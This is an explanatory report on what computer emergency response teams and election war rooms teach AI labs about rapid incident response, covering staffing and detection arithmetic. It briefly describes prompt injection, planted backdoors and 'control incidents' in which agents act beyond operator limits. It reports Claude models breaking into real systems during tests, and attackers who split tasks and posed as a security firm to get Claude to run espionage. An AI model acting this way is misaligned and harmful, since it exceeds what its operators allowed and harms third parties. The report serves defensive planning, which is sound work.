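# What Election Operations Centers and Cyber Emergency Teams Teach About Rapid AI Incident Response

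## What the three kinds of response team do

Incident response means dealing with harm on a computer system or online service while the harm is still happening. Responders have to notice the trouble, decide what to do, stop it or slow it down, and tell the people affected. Countries have had computer emergency response teams since the late 1980s, and social media platforms have run election operations centers since 2018. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, now have their own teams to deal with people who use those models to do harm.

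The AI teams are the newest and have the fewest written procedures. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had leaders from industry, government and civil society rank AI security work by cost-effectiveness. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third, which suggests the field does not yet have good ones. The two older fields have decades of practice between them, including some well-documented failures.

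### Computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) is a standing body that receives reports of cyber incidents, warns those at risk and coordinates the response. The affected computers usually belong to universities, companies or government departments rather than to the CERT.

The first CERT was created in response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It began spreading across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers, on the evening of Wednesday, November 2, 1988. The worm is named after its author, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common utility programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let machines on a trusted list log in to one another without a password. It destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself until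 the computers it had reached slowed down or became unusable.

The audit office of the US Congress reconstructed the timeline (GAO, 1989). The first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early the next morning the worm was on thousands of machines. Researchers, most of them at universities, analyzed the worm on Thursday, and by late that night a group at Berkeley had posted patches for both flaws. Most sites were clean by Friday evening.

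Two days was a good technical result for people with no plan, but their coordination was much worse. Users who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and people fell back on telephones and fax machines. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and had no Unix expert on site to judge which was reliable. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but also cut them off from news about the fixes, and some reportedly still had not reconnected almost a month later. Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected, because no one was responsible for counting them. The usual figure of 6,000 seems to rest on an estimate that the worm had reached 10 percent of MIT's machines, which someone then extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

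The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon body that had created the Internet's forerunner, reacted quickly. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), William Scherlis, then at DARPA, wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", and on November 14, twelve days after the worm, a DARPA deputy director and the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute agreed to set one up in Pittsburgh, though it got a different name.

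DARPA (1988) announced that December that the new team would coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. Its reason, which still holds, was that the network had so many kinds of computers and software, each with its own weaknesses, that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house. GAO found that the team started with a five-person center and more than 100 specialists who had agreed to be on call. DeHart (1989) wrote to users on the team's behalf and offered them a single point of contact at any hour, which they had lacked in November.

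Other organizations copied the idea. The Department of Energy began building its own center in February 1989, and the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists several teams offering 24-hour service. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security and Carnegie Mellon set up US-CERT as a national coordination point. Even with these teams in place, a veteran of the episode at Purdue University complained in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that some organizations still refuse to disclose intrusions, and that what they do share is often late or incomplete.

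### Election operations centers

An election operations center, often called a war room, is a temporary team of a company's specialists who handle election-related abuse as it happens. The abuse might be a false post about when to vote, a burst of spam, or a foreign government's network of fake accounts.

Platforms built these centers because of what happened in 2016, when operatives linked to the Russian government used Facebook to target Americans during the presidential campaign. Days after the vote, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still dismissing the idea that false stories on the site had influenced the result. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate intelligence committee in *Testimony of Sheryl Sandberg* that the CIA, NSA and FBI had revealed key elements of the Russian campaign in January 2017. That was two months after the election,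 too late to contain the campaign.

Facebook opened its first physical war room in September 2018, before elections in Brazil and the United States. Writing from inside the company, Chakrabarti (2018) said in *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time* that having the experts in one place let them make decisions faster. AI companies have since adopted the format, and OpenAI ran an Election Operations Center for the November 2026 midterms, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).

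A platform's team can take down a post without outside permission because the post sits on the company's own servers. A CERT generally lacks this power.

### Incident response at an AI lab

A lab that sells access to a model handles customers' requests on systems it controls, so its incident response begins with monitoring those requests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes teams that look for patterns of misuse and investigate them. The company may then restrict or terminate the user's access, and it has published regular reports on its findings since February 2024. Anthropic combines classifiers, automated filters that score inputs or outputs for signs of prohibited use, with a threat intelligence team that investigates and disrupts coordinated abuse.

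Both companies wrote these descriptions with elections in mind, but a lab needs much the same equipment against a phishing gang. It also has to handle quite different kinds of incident. The AI system may be the target, as when thieves break in to steal the model, or the attacker's tool, as when a fraudster uses it to write more convincing phishing messages. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides on how the US government's standard guide to incident response might need to change, separates these two roles. An AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself, may also do something harmful that nobody asked for.

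### Misuse and control incidents

Live misuse is harmful use of a model, by a person or group, that is still going on when the lab learns of it. For example, a lab might notice on the second day of a week-long attempt that a criminal is using its coding model to break into a hospital's network. The lab could still intervene during the remaining five days. If it found the logs a month later, it would be investigating misuse that had already ended.

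A control incident, by contrast, starts with an AI agent's own actions. The current official definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that NIST (the US standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) issued in October 2026. (The agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people write AI.) Under that definition, an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether those limits keep it within its task or keep humans in charge. An event that caused no control incident but could foreseeably have done so is a near-miss.

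Whether an incident counts as misuse or as a control incident depends on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", by which NIST, NSA and CISA mean that neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent reads and follows them. To the operator, it may look as though the agent acted on its own, but the agencies count the action as instructed because an adversary gave the instruction. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If an agent breaks into a supplier's network because a thief told it to, that is misuse, however much of the work the agent did unaided. It would be a control incident if the agent broke into the same network while trying to finish a routine software test, since nobody directed it to break in.

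The agencies also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes payments that nobody authorized.

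In the first hour, a lab may not know whether it is dealing with misuse or a control incident. Strange activity from an agent could come from a stolen account, a planted instruction or the agent itself, and the same people may have to investigate all three. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, reported that OpenAI's center was watching both for models acting in a rogue way and for people breaking the company's terms. This report is about misuse and covers control incidents only where they test the same parts of a response, such as the alarms, the on-call staff and the means of shutting something off.

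### Measuring a response

To compare teams this different, it helps to have one simple measure. Split the life of an incident into three stages:

- Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until the team notices it.
- Time to decide runs from then until someone with the authority to act gives the order.
- Time to contain runs from the order until the harm stops or drops to a level the team can live with.

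Total exposure is the sum of the three. If the harm arrives at a steady rate, then

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to contain).

In a hypothetical case, a fraud ring uses a model to send 50 scam messages an hour. The lab takes 20 hours to notice, 3 to decide what to do and 1 to close the accounts. The table shows what happens if the lab halves the time for only one stage.

| Change | Detect | Decide | Contain | Total exposure | Messages sent |
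|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 h | 3 h | 1 h | 24 h | 1,200 |
| Halve time to contain | 20 h | 3 h | 0.5 h | 23.5 h | 1,175 |
| Halve time to decide | 20 h | 1.5 h | 1 h | 22.5 h | 1,125 |
| Halve time to detect | 10 h | 3 h | 1 h | 14 h | 700 |

Each hour the lab saves, at any stage, prevents 50 messages. The slowest stage matters most because it has the most hours to cut. A lab with an excellent off-switch but poor detection will still send nearly all of the 1,200 messages.

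Delay does more damage when harm compounds. If the ring starts with 10 hijacked accounts and doubles them every 4 hours, it has about 113 after 14 hours and 640 after 24. Stopping it ten hours sooner, which cut the steady harm by 42 percent, now cuts the total by 82 percent. The Morris worm spread more like this on its first night.

Total exposure is a good guide to harm that continues or repeats, but a poor one to harm that happens all at once. If a model gives someone one dangerous piece of information, for example, closing the account an hour later does not undo the disclosure.

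Notification, meaning telling victims, other companies or the government, is timed separately from containment. A team can warn people before it has contained anything, or stop the harm and tell nobody for weeks. A prompt warning can let potential victims protect themselves, but a report to a regulator does not by itself stop an attack, so adding the two times together would give a confusing measure. The two do affect each other. The sites that disconnected in 1988 improved their containment but made their notification worse by doing so.

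Another team's reported response time also depends on when it started counting. During Brazil's 2018 election, a false post claimed that voting had moved from October 7 to October 8. Chakrabarti reported that Facebook removed it in under an hour and removed other versions within two. After the first-round results, hateful posts about people from the country's northeast spiked, and staff took them down within two hours of the automated alerts. These times are fast, though they come from the company itself. The two hours for the hateful posts include the time to decide and contain, but not the time the posts were up before the alerts. The false post about the voting date had already begun to go viral when Facebook caught it.

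### Limits of the comparison

Elections happen on known dates, so Facebook could gather its people in the final weeks before the midterms, as CBS News described, and OpenAI could plan to keep its center open until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI. Fraud rings can act at any time, and a lab cannot keep a room full of specialists on alert all year. Anthropic describes its classifiers and investigators as an "always-on" defense, which is closer to how a CERT works.

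Election abuse on a platform is also mostly public. Voters, reporters and rival campaigns can see a false post and complain about it, and Facebook's team followed the news and other social networks for hints of what might spread. Because chatbot conversations are private, outsiders may learn of misuse only when the output reaches them, perhaps as a scam email, and even then they may not know which model wrote it. Labs should therefore expect less outside help with detection than platforms get.

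Another difference is that CERTs can usually only give advice. GAO noted that the first one had "no authority" beyond making recommendations. More than a month after the 1988 worm, several software vendors reportedly still had not supplied patches for the flaws it had used. Officials at one large vendor explained that a single fix could require about 12 different patches, and that sending one to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Even when a patch was available, it might not be installed everywhere. Berkeley released one for a different flaw in October 1988, and the research company Mitre applied it to many of its computers, but intruders got in that autumn through a computer it had missed. In the CERT record, containment was often slow because other people had to be persuaded to act, whereas a lab can suspend an account on its own service without persuading anyone outside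 the lab.

That advantage lasts only while the model stays on the lab's systems. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, put these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Users can alter them and run them without oversight, and the release is irreversible. The developer can't close accounts or monitor traffic on downloaded copies, so, like the first CERT, it can do little more than warn people and recommend fixes. Because misuse of these models is so hard to prevent, Bengio and colleagues call for research on making society more resilient to it.

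## Who staffs the response

A lab can suspend an account without outside approval, but only if someone is on duty who can recognize misuse and has the authority to act. Platforms have mostly brought specialists together for a few weeks around an election, while CERTs keep permanent staff working in shifts. OpenAI and Anthropic used some of both approaches in 2026.

### Facebook's 2018 war room

Facebook's first war room was a conference room at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Chakrabarti put the staff at over two dozen, from the company's threat intelligence, data science, software engineering, research, community operations and legal teams. Reporters toured the room that October. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Hopes Election ‘War Room’ Can Repel a Flood of Election Interference*, counted about 20 employees, and WAMC's *Facebook, Exploited By Influence Campaigns, Tries To Clamp Down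 With 'War Room'* mentioned about 20 workstations. Their lower numbers may only reflect who was on shift.

The war room had roughly one seat for every thousand people in the whole effort. According to WHYY's *Facebook’s election ‘war room’ takes aim at fake information* (2018), more than 20 teams across the company coordinated over 20,000 people, mostly contractors, who worked on fake accounts, false stories and other abuse.

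Work in the room usually began when a dashboard alerted staff to an unusual spike in viral news, spam or attempts to stop people voting. Data scientists then checked whether the spike reflected a real problem. If it did, they passed the problem to the operations team, which could remove the posts. Other screens showed cable news, a Twitter feed and a video link to Facebook's elections teams in Washington and Austin.

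Facebook removed the false post about Brazil's election date in under an hour. Software flagged it, and staff decided that it broke the rules. This was an easy case because an election date is a matter of public record, so nobody had to weigh a disputed claim. They might have needed much longer for a post that was misleading without being plainly false.

Chakrabarti told reporters that the staff could have worked remotely, but Facebook wanted them together for speed. Facebook contacted people at Twitter and Reddit online, however, because bringing them into the room would waste time the responders needed, its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, told Vanian.

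### Meta's later centers

In October 2018 Facebook had not decided whether to keep the room. Katie Harbath, who ran its global politics and government outreach, told one reporter that it would probably become permanent and another that the company would reassess it after the midterms. Facebook kept the format and reopened it for particular elections. It ran a center in Dublin for the 2019 European Parliament elections. In 2020 the US operation ran largely online because most of the company's office staff were working from home. In 2024 the company, renamed Meta in 2021, ran centers for major elections around the world, including those in India, the European Union and the United States.

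A temporary center has to borrow its staff from permanent teams. One of the most important teams Facebook's center drew on was the civic integrity team, which Chakrabarti had led and which worked on elections and other political harms. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dissolved it as a separate unit and moved its members into a larger integrity organization. The company said this would spread their expertise more widely. Frances Haugen, a former member who later leaked internal documents, said Facebook had treated the danger as over once the vote had passed.

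Rioters attacked the US Capitol about five weeks after Facebook broke up the team. It is hard to say how much the reorganization mattered, partly because Facebook had also relaxed some of its break-glass measures, restrictions it had prepared for an emergency. But the timing was poor, because the dispute over the result was still growing after the votes had been counted. A company that sends its specialists away on a date chosen in advance may do so before the harm has ended.

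### How CERTs fill their desks

Incidents can happen at any time, so a CERT organizes its staff in shifts. In many teams, a duty officer takes incoming reports and serves as the contact for outsiders. Security operations centers, where analysts watch an organization's networks, often divide those analysts into tiers. The first tier checks alerts and discards false ones, the second investigates the rest, and the third consists of specialists, such as people who take apart malicious software. Tiers save the specialists' time, but every handover delays the decision. Facebook had the same problem when an alarm went first to a data scientist and then to the operations team, which may be why it wanted those people in one room.

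Each CERT also has a defined constituency, meaning the people and organizations it serves. This might be one university, a company or all the government departments of a country. Callers can use the definition to check whether they have reached the right team, and managers can use it to estimate how much work to staff for. An AI lab would find its constituency harder to define. Its customers are an obvious part, but someone who receives a scam email written with its model may never have used the model. If the lab accepts reports only from account holders, it will miss reports from some of the people best placed to notice misuse.

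Two widely used frameworks help CERTs plan. One is a list of services a team might offer, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It groups the services into five areas: monitoring for security events, managing incidents, handling vulnerabilities, tracking the wider threat situation, and sharing knowledge through training and advice. No team has to offer everything. A small team can use the list to decide what it will not do, since each service it promises will need someone to provide it.

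The other framework, SIM3, measures how mature a team is. An assessor scores the team from 0 to 4 on more than 40 points, grouped under organization, people, tools and processes. A practice that staff know but haven't written down scores 1, and one that the team has written down and its head has approved scores 3. A score of 4 also requires someone above the team to check the practice. On staffing, SIM3 covers how the team will cope with illness, holidays and resignations, and sets a minimum of three members.

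Research on what makes these teams work is more scattered. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 457 publications for *SoK*, a review of the factors that influence incident response, and kept the 105 that met their standards. They left out military and intelligence teams, whose duties and hierarchies are often set by law. The review also covers a 2017 study of incident response by several teams at once, in which Pfleeger recommended cross-training people in parts of one another's jobs. This would help a lab too, because if only one engineer knows how to restrict a model's access to a tool, no one can do it while that engineer is on holiday.

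Public CERTs can also lose staff for reasons unrelated to workload. CISA, which absorbed the work of US-CERT, had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, after dismissals, buyouts and resignations. Early in 2025 it put election security staff on leave and stopped funding a center through which local election offices shared warnings. When its parent department's funding lapsed in February 2026, CISA planned to keep just over a third of its remaining employees at work. These totals cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many people it lost from the teams that answer urgent calls. Still, a lab that plans to rely on CISA for part of its emergency response should check which staff will be available.

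### The coverage arithmetic

SIM3's minimum of three people is enough to survive a resignation but far too few to keep a desk staffed at all times. A week has 168 hours. Someone with a 40-hour contract might be available for about 32 of them on average, after leave, sickness, training and handovers. One seat therefore needs

168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people.

With five people, the team is still eight hours short each week and has to find overtime.

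That is a lot to pay for one chair, so it helps to know what a team gets for it. Suppose alerts are equally likely at every hour and wait until someone is on duty. An alert that arrives during an unstaffed gap waits, on average, half the length of the gap. Longer gaps also catch more alerts, so the average wait over all alerts is

average wait = (sum of each gap squared) ÷ (2 × 168).

A desk that opens from 9 to 5 on weekdays is closed for four 16-hour nights and one 64-hour weekend each week. The average wait is (4 × 16² + 64²) ÷ 336, or about 15 hours. The table compares this with longer opening hours.

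| Hours covered | People for one seat | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, weekdays only | 1.25 | 15.2 h | 64 h |
| 8 hours, every day | 1.75 | 5.3 h | 16 h |
| 16 hours, every day | 3.5 | 1.3 h | 8 h |
| 24 hours, every day | 5.25 | 0 h | 0 h |

Opening at weekends requires the least extra staff of any improvement. It takes half a person more and saves an average of ten hours per alert, which means about 500 fewer messages from the fraud ring that sends 50 scam messages an hour. Going from 16 hours a day to 24 takes another 1.75 people and saves only 80 minutes on average. However, these averages understate the delay an attacker can cause at a part-time desk, because an attacker who knows the opening hours can start on a Friday evening.

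One person can watch for alerts but can rarely handle a whole incident. Facebook's process suggests four roles: someone to watch the alarms, an investigator, a person from policy or legal who can decide what to do, and an engineer or operator who can carry out the decision. Filling all four roles at all times takes 21 people, at 5.25 people per role.

That is close to the size of Facebook's war room, but Facebook had about 20 stations to fill. Staffing them all day and night would have taken about 105 people working normal hours. For a few weeks, a company can ask each person to work 56 hours a week, which lets three people cover each role and 12 cover all four. WHYY reported that Facebook's staff could leave the room during a shift only for short bathroom breaks or to get food to eat at their desks. People may accept those conditions before an election, but many would probably quit if they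 lasted a year.

The amount of staff time that permanent staffing requires is clearer over a full year. The next table shows person-weeks for the same four roles. A person-week is one person's 32 available hours, and the surge lasts six weeks.

| Staffing | Person-weeks a year | Cover outside the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Four roles all year | 1,092 | All four roles |
| Four roles for six weeks | 126 | None |
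| One role all year, three more for six weeks | 368 | One role, with others on call |

The mixed arrangement costs about a third as much as full permanent cover. Outside the surge, the person on duty checks an alert and then phones the investigator, decision-maker or engineer who is on call. If the on-call person takes half an hour to get to a computer, that is still much less than the 15 hours lost with a weekday desk. The arrangement only works if those on call have agreed to answer at night, which usually depends on pay as well as duty.

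Surge staffing also has drawbacks that aren't in the table. The borrowed people stop doing their normal jobs, and they need to know the tools before they arrive. The mixed model looks like the best default for a lab because someone is always watching, and the other three roles can join the shift for elections and the lab's model launches, when users first get new capabilities and the lab has little experience of how people will abuse them.

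### The 2026 midterm teams

OpenAI and Anthropic had permanent investigators long before they opened a war room. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) listed an Intelligence and Investigations team at OpenAI and threat intelligence teams at Anthropic and Google. Not every developer had made comparable plans, and xAI had no clear election policies.

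Investigators have to make judgments that an alarm can't. On OpenAI's online forum, a member of its team described the work as catching what the company's other systems had missed and deciding how to respond. The work extends beyond elections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations its team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A team with that range works year-round, and its members are the obvious people to borrow in an election week.

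News of OpenAI's Election Operations Center came on October 28, six days before the vote. Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring OpenAI's teams together to respond quickly and enforce its policies, according to WPXI. It is unclear from the coverage whether Lawson or someone else ran the center. The center planned to stay open until all votes were counted, which was sensible because close US races can take days or weeks to settle and false claims about the count can spread in the meantime.

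It is also unclear exactly who staffed the center. In an election statement first published months earlier, OpenAI named its Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security and Integrity teams as the ones that look for election abuse. Those teams probably supplied much of the center's staff, though an October 20 update to the statement did not mention the center. Parks reported that the center watched for rogue models, which would also require engineers who understand the models.

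Less is public about Anthropic's team. *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息* (陈, 2026), a short election-day item in the Shanghai outlet The Paper, reported that both companies had set up dedicated war rooms for the first time. According to Life.ru's *Дипфейки и кибератаки* (2026), a secondhand account from a Russian outlet with state funding, a New York Times story that day said the two companies' teams were monitoring misuse around the clock. If that is right, by the arithmetic above each seat needed at least three people working very long hours, or five or six working normal ones. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published a month after the vote, is mainly about how people used Claude but also reports that misuse remained rare. It remains unclear who led Anthropic's war room, which functions it included and when it closed.

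### Are war rooms just publicity?

Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the war room an old playbook and asked whether it was working. Critics had asked the same about Facebook's original war room. Angelo Carusone, president of the monitoring group Media Matters, told WHYY that Facebook seemed more concerned with avoiding another public relations disaster than with solving the problem. Molly McKew, an information warfare researcher, said the operation was too opaque for outsiders to know whether it helped or was just a "temporary conference room with a bunch of computer monitors in it".

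The suspicion had some basis. Facebook invited reporters in but would not let them examine the staff's screens, and it asked them not to mention some of the equipment. Its executives stressed to Vanian that much of the work was happening elsewhere. Vanian concluded that the room was a minor but visible part of that work, which made it "PR-friendly".

Some of the figures Facebook offered are weak evidence against the critics. WHYY reported that Facebook credited the war room, along with its other patrolling, with removing 1.3 billion fake accounts over the past year, though the room had been open for only about a month. WAMC quoted Chakrabarti as saying that advances in AI had helped Facebook block the same number of accounts from forming in a recent six-month period. Over either period, most of the work must have happened before the war room opened.

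The Brazilian removals are better evidence because they involved particular posts and the staff's decisions about them, but Facebook's accounts differ. Chakrabarti told Vanian that the company had removed the false election date before it could go viral "at all", but wrote in the company's own post that it had begun to go viral. The written version is less flattering and so probably more reliable. Neither account gives the number of people who saw the false date.

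Other events in Brazil suggest that staff in the room could miss a lot. The country's electoral court complained about misinformation on Facebook and WhatsApp and ordered Facebook to take down more than 30 links to false reports about a politician. Chakrabarti also admitted that "bugs" had prevented some actions against manipulation in the first round, but would not say which. Kevin Mandia, the head of a security company that worked for Facebook, guessed that investigators across the field had found only 3 to 5 percent of hidden foreign campaigns. Seating people together would not have helped much with campaigns that had set off no alarm.

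So the charge is partly right. Facebook's war room probably shortened the time to decide on posts the company had already noticed, but there is no comparison with similar posts handled remotely, and little sign that the room itself improved detection. Some of the publicity may also have discouraged people who were thinking of trying to interfere, though no one has measured that.

The 2026 record points toward the permanent teams. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. The company disclosed this in early October, weeks before the news of its election center. The lack of a comparable success in November proves nothing against the center, because a quiet election would have given even an excellent one little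 to show. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle more of the question by publishing how many alerts their war rooms received and how long each took to resolve; Facebook gave times for just two incidents in 2018.

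## How misuse is detected

In the example of the fraud ring, the lab was unaware of the misuse for 20 of the 24 hours. Even a well-staffed response team can't respond until something alerts it. At an AI lab, the alert might come from a classifier, an analysis of many conversations at once, an investigator following a lead, or someone outside the company.

### Classifiers

The lab sets a threshold for a classifier's score, and the system either blocks anything that scores higher or queues it for a person to review. Software can do this for every conversation within seconds, which no team of people could.

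Classifiers back up the model's own refusals, which usually work but sometimes fail. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. In simulated influence operations that unfolded over several messages, the two models responded appropriately 94 and 90 percent of the time, respectively.

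Classifiers are also likely to perform poorly when someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. A request for a short biography of a freelance journalist is nearly always innocent, but it is part of a deception if the journalist doesn't exist and a foreign government plans to publish articles under that name. If the same people requested six other biographies last week, a classifier that scores one conversation at a time can't take that into account.

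### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.002 percent (20 in a million) broke the company's election rules.

Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent conversations. (Both rates are hypothetical.) In a million conversations,

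real alerts = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alerts = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9 percent.

The filter correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent conversations, yet only one in every 54 alerts is a real violation. There are 50,000 innocent conversations for each violation, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

The next table shows what happens if the lab improves the filter, assuming that a reviewer needs five minutes per alert.

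| Violations caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 85 h |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 85 h |
| 95% | 0.01% | 19 | 100 | 16% | 10 h |
| 70% | 0.01% | 14 | 100 | 12% | 9.5 h |

Catching every violation barely changes the reviewers' workload, while cutting false alarms to a tenth saves 75 hours. The last row is probably a more realistic version of that cut, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which also lets more real violations through.

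A lab also needs a large test to know which row applies to its filter. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless requests, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

If a million conversations is one week's traffic, the original filter raises about six alerts an hour. Reviewing them would fill half the time of one reviewer position staffed around the clock. At ten million conversations a week, the lab would need five such positions, or about 26 people, to find 190 violations of its election rules. Fraud, hacking and biological misuse would need reviewers too. A reviewer who has just closed 50 false alarms may also close the next alert too quickly.

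Reviewers' workload probably jumps at election time even if misuse does not. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, were about elections or voting, according to the company's December review. In the October sample the figure was 0.51 percent. If most false alarms about election abuse come from innocent conversations about voting, a tenfold rise in those conversations means nearly ten times as many false alarms, which is a good reason to bring in extra reviewers for the week.

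A second automated check can save reviewers a lot of time. If another AI system examines the 1,019 alerts, keeps 95 percent of the real ones and mistakenly keeps 2 percent of the false ones, people are left with 18 real alerts and 20 false ones, which they can review in about three hours. This assumes that the two systems make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic because a cover story that gets past one may well get past the other.

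Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale in 2026, when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These were control incidents, but the company had the same problem of finding a few cases in a very large number of records. Its first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 460 years of staff time at five minutes per transcript and 32 hours a week. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

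Anthropic searched so widely because a narrower search had missed an incident. It had first checked roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigator, staff found more transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. The first search had not included those transcripts, so a better filter would not have helped.

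### What a sample can show

Aggregate analysis means studying many conversations together to find patterns. Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses an AI model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can study the groups without reading everyone's chats. Anthropic used it to track conversations about the 2024 US election, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. Roughly two-thirds of these asked for analysis or explanation of topics such as policies and current events, and a small proportion broke the rules.

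This kind of analysis can catch abuse that classifiers weren't built to detect. In its early work with Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did. Clio also helped the company find mistakes by its classifiers, which had flagged some job seekers for asking about their own résumés.

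But a sample is a poor way to look for rare events. At 0.002 percent, 250,000 conversations contain about five violations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 47 per million. The conclusion about false alarms still holds across that range, because only 0.6 to 4.3 percent of alerts would be real. However, the sample reveals little about what kinds of election abuse occur. If one kind occurs once in a million conversations, there is a 78 percent chance that a sample this size contains no example of it.

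Coordinated campaigns are even easier to miss. If a foreign government's operatives hold 40 conversations in a week when the lab handles 100 million, the chance that at least one of the 40 ends up in the sample is about 10 percent, and a single conversation would probably not look like part of a campaign.

Sampling may also leave out the customers who matter most. In spring 2026 Anthropic piloted a newer tool, Anthropic Insights, with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR. Each got results from about 250,000 conversations, all from people on individual plans. The pilot excluded business customers and anyone using the API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly to a model. There are good privacy reasons for excluding them, but someone running a large automated operation would probably use the API.

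### Threat intelligence teams

An investigator usually starts with a lead, such as a flagged account or a technical detail in another company's report, and looks for other accounts connected to it. These accounts might share payment details, IP addresses or oddly similar wording. The work is slow, but it can reveal a plan that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests.

Grouping alerts by account also helps with false alarms. With the hypothetical filter above, only about 1 in 100,000 innocent users with 40 conversations would get three or more false flags, while someone whose 40 conversations all broke the rules would get about 38 flags. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a filter tends to repeat its mistakes about the same person; for example, a novelist writing about a rigged election might set it off every day.

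The best-known investigation began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. The activity was part of what Anthropic calls the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a handful of important decisions.

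The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defenses, and they had divided the attacks into small tasks. This worked for a while, but Anthropic says it eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as they found them, and contacted victims and the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on November 13. It did not say when the attacks had started, so the time to detection is unknown, but some of the break-ins succeeded before the attackers were detected.

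Some attacks are over long before a ten-day investigation could finish. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. At one software company, the thieves went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another case, they used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lab that detects the misuse the next day is too late to protect that victim, but it may still protect the thieves' other intended targets.

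The same group stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, from some of its victims. It used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. This kind of misuse is hard for a lab to detect because the requests appear to come from a paying customer. It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the activity or who cut off the key, so three weeks is not a precise measure of detection time. Still, the group used the key for about 500 hours, whereas the fraud ring in the example had only 24 hours.

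Unlike the victims' own security staff, labs can look for misuse in conversations with their models. The report also covers a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators set up AI agents to test their malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected, so a list of known malware was of little use to victims. But the rewriting took place in conversations with Claude, where Anthropic could look for it.

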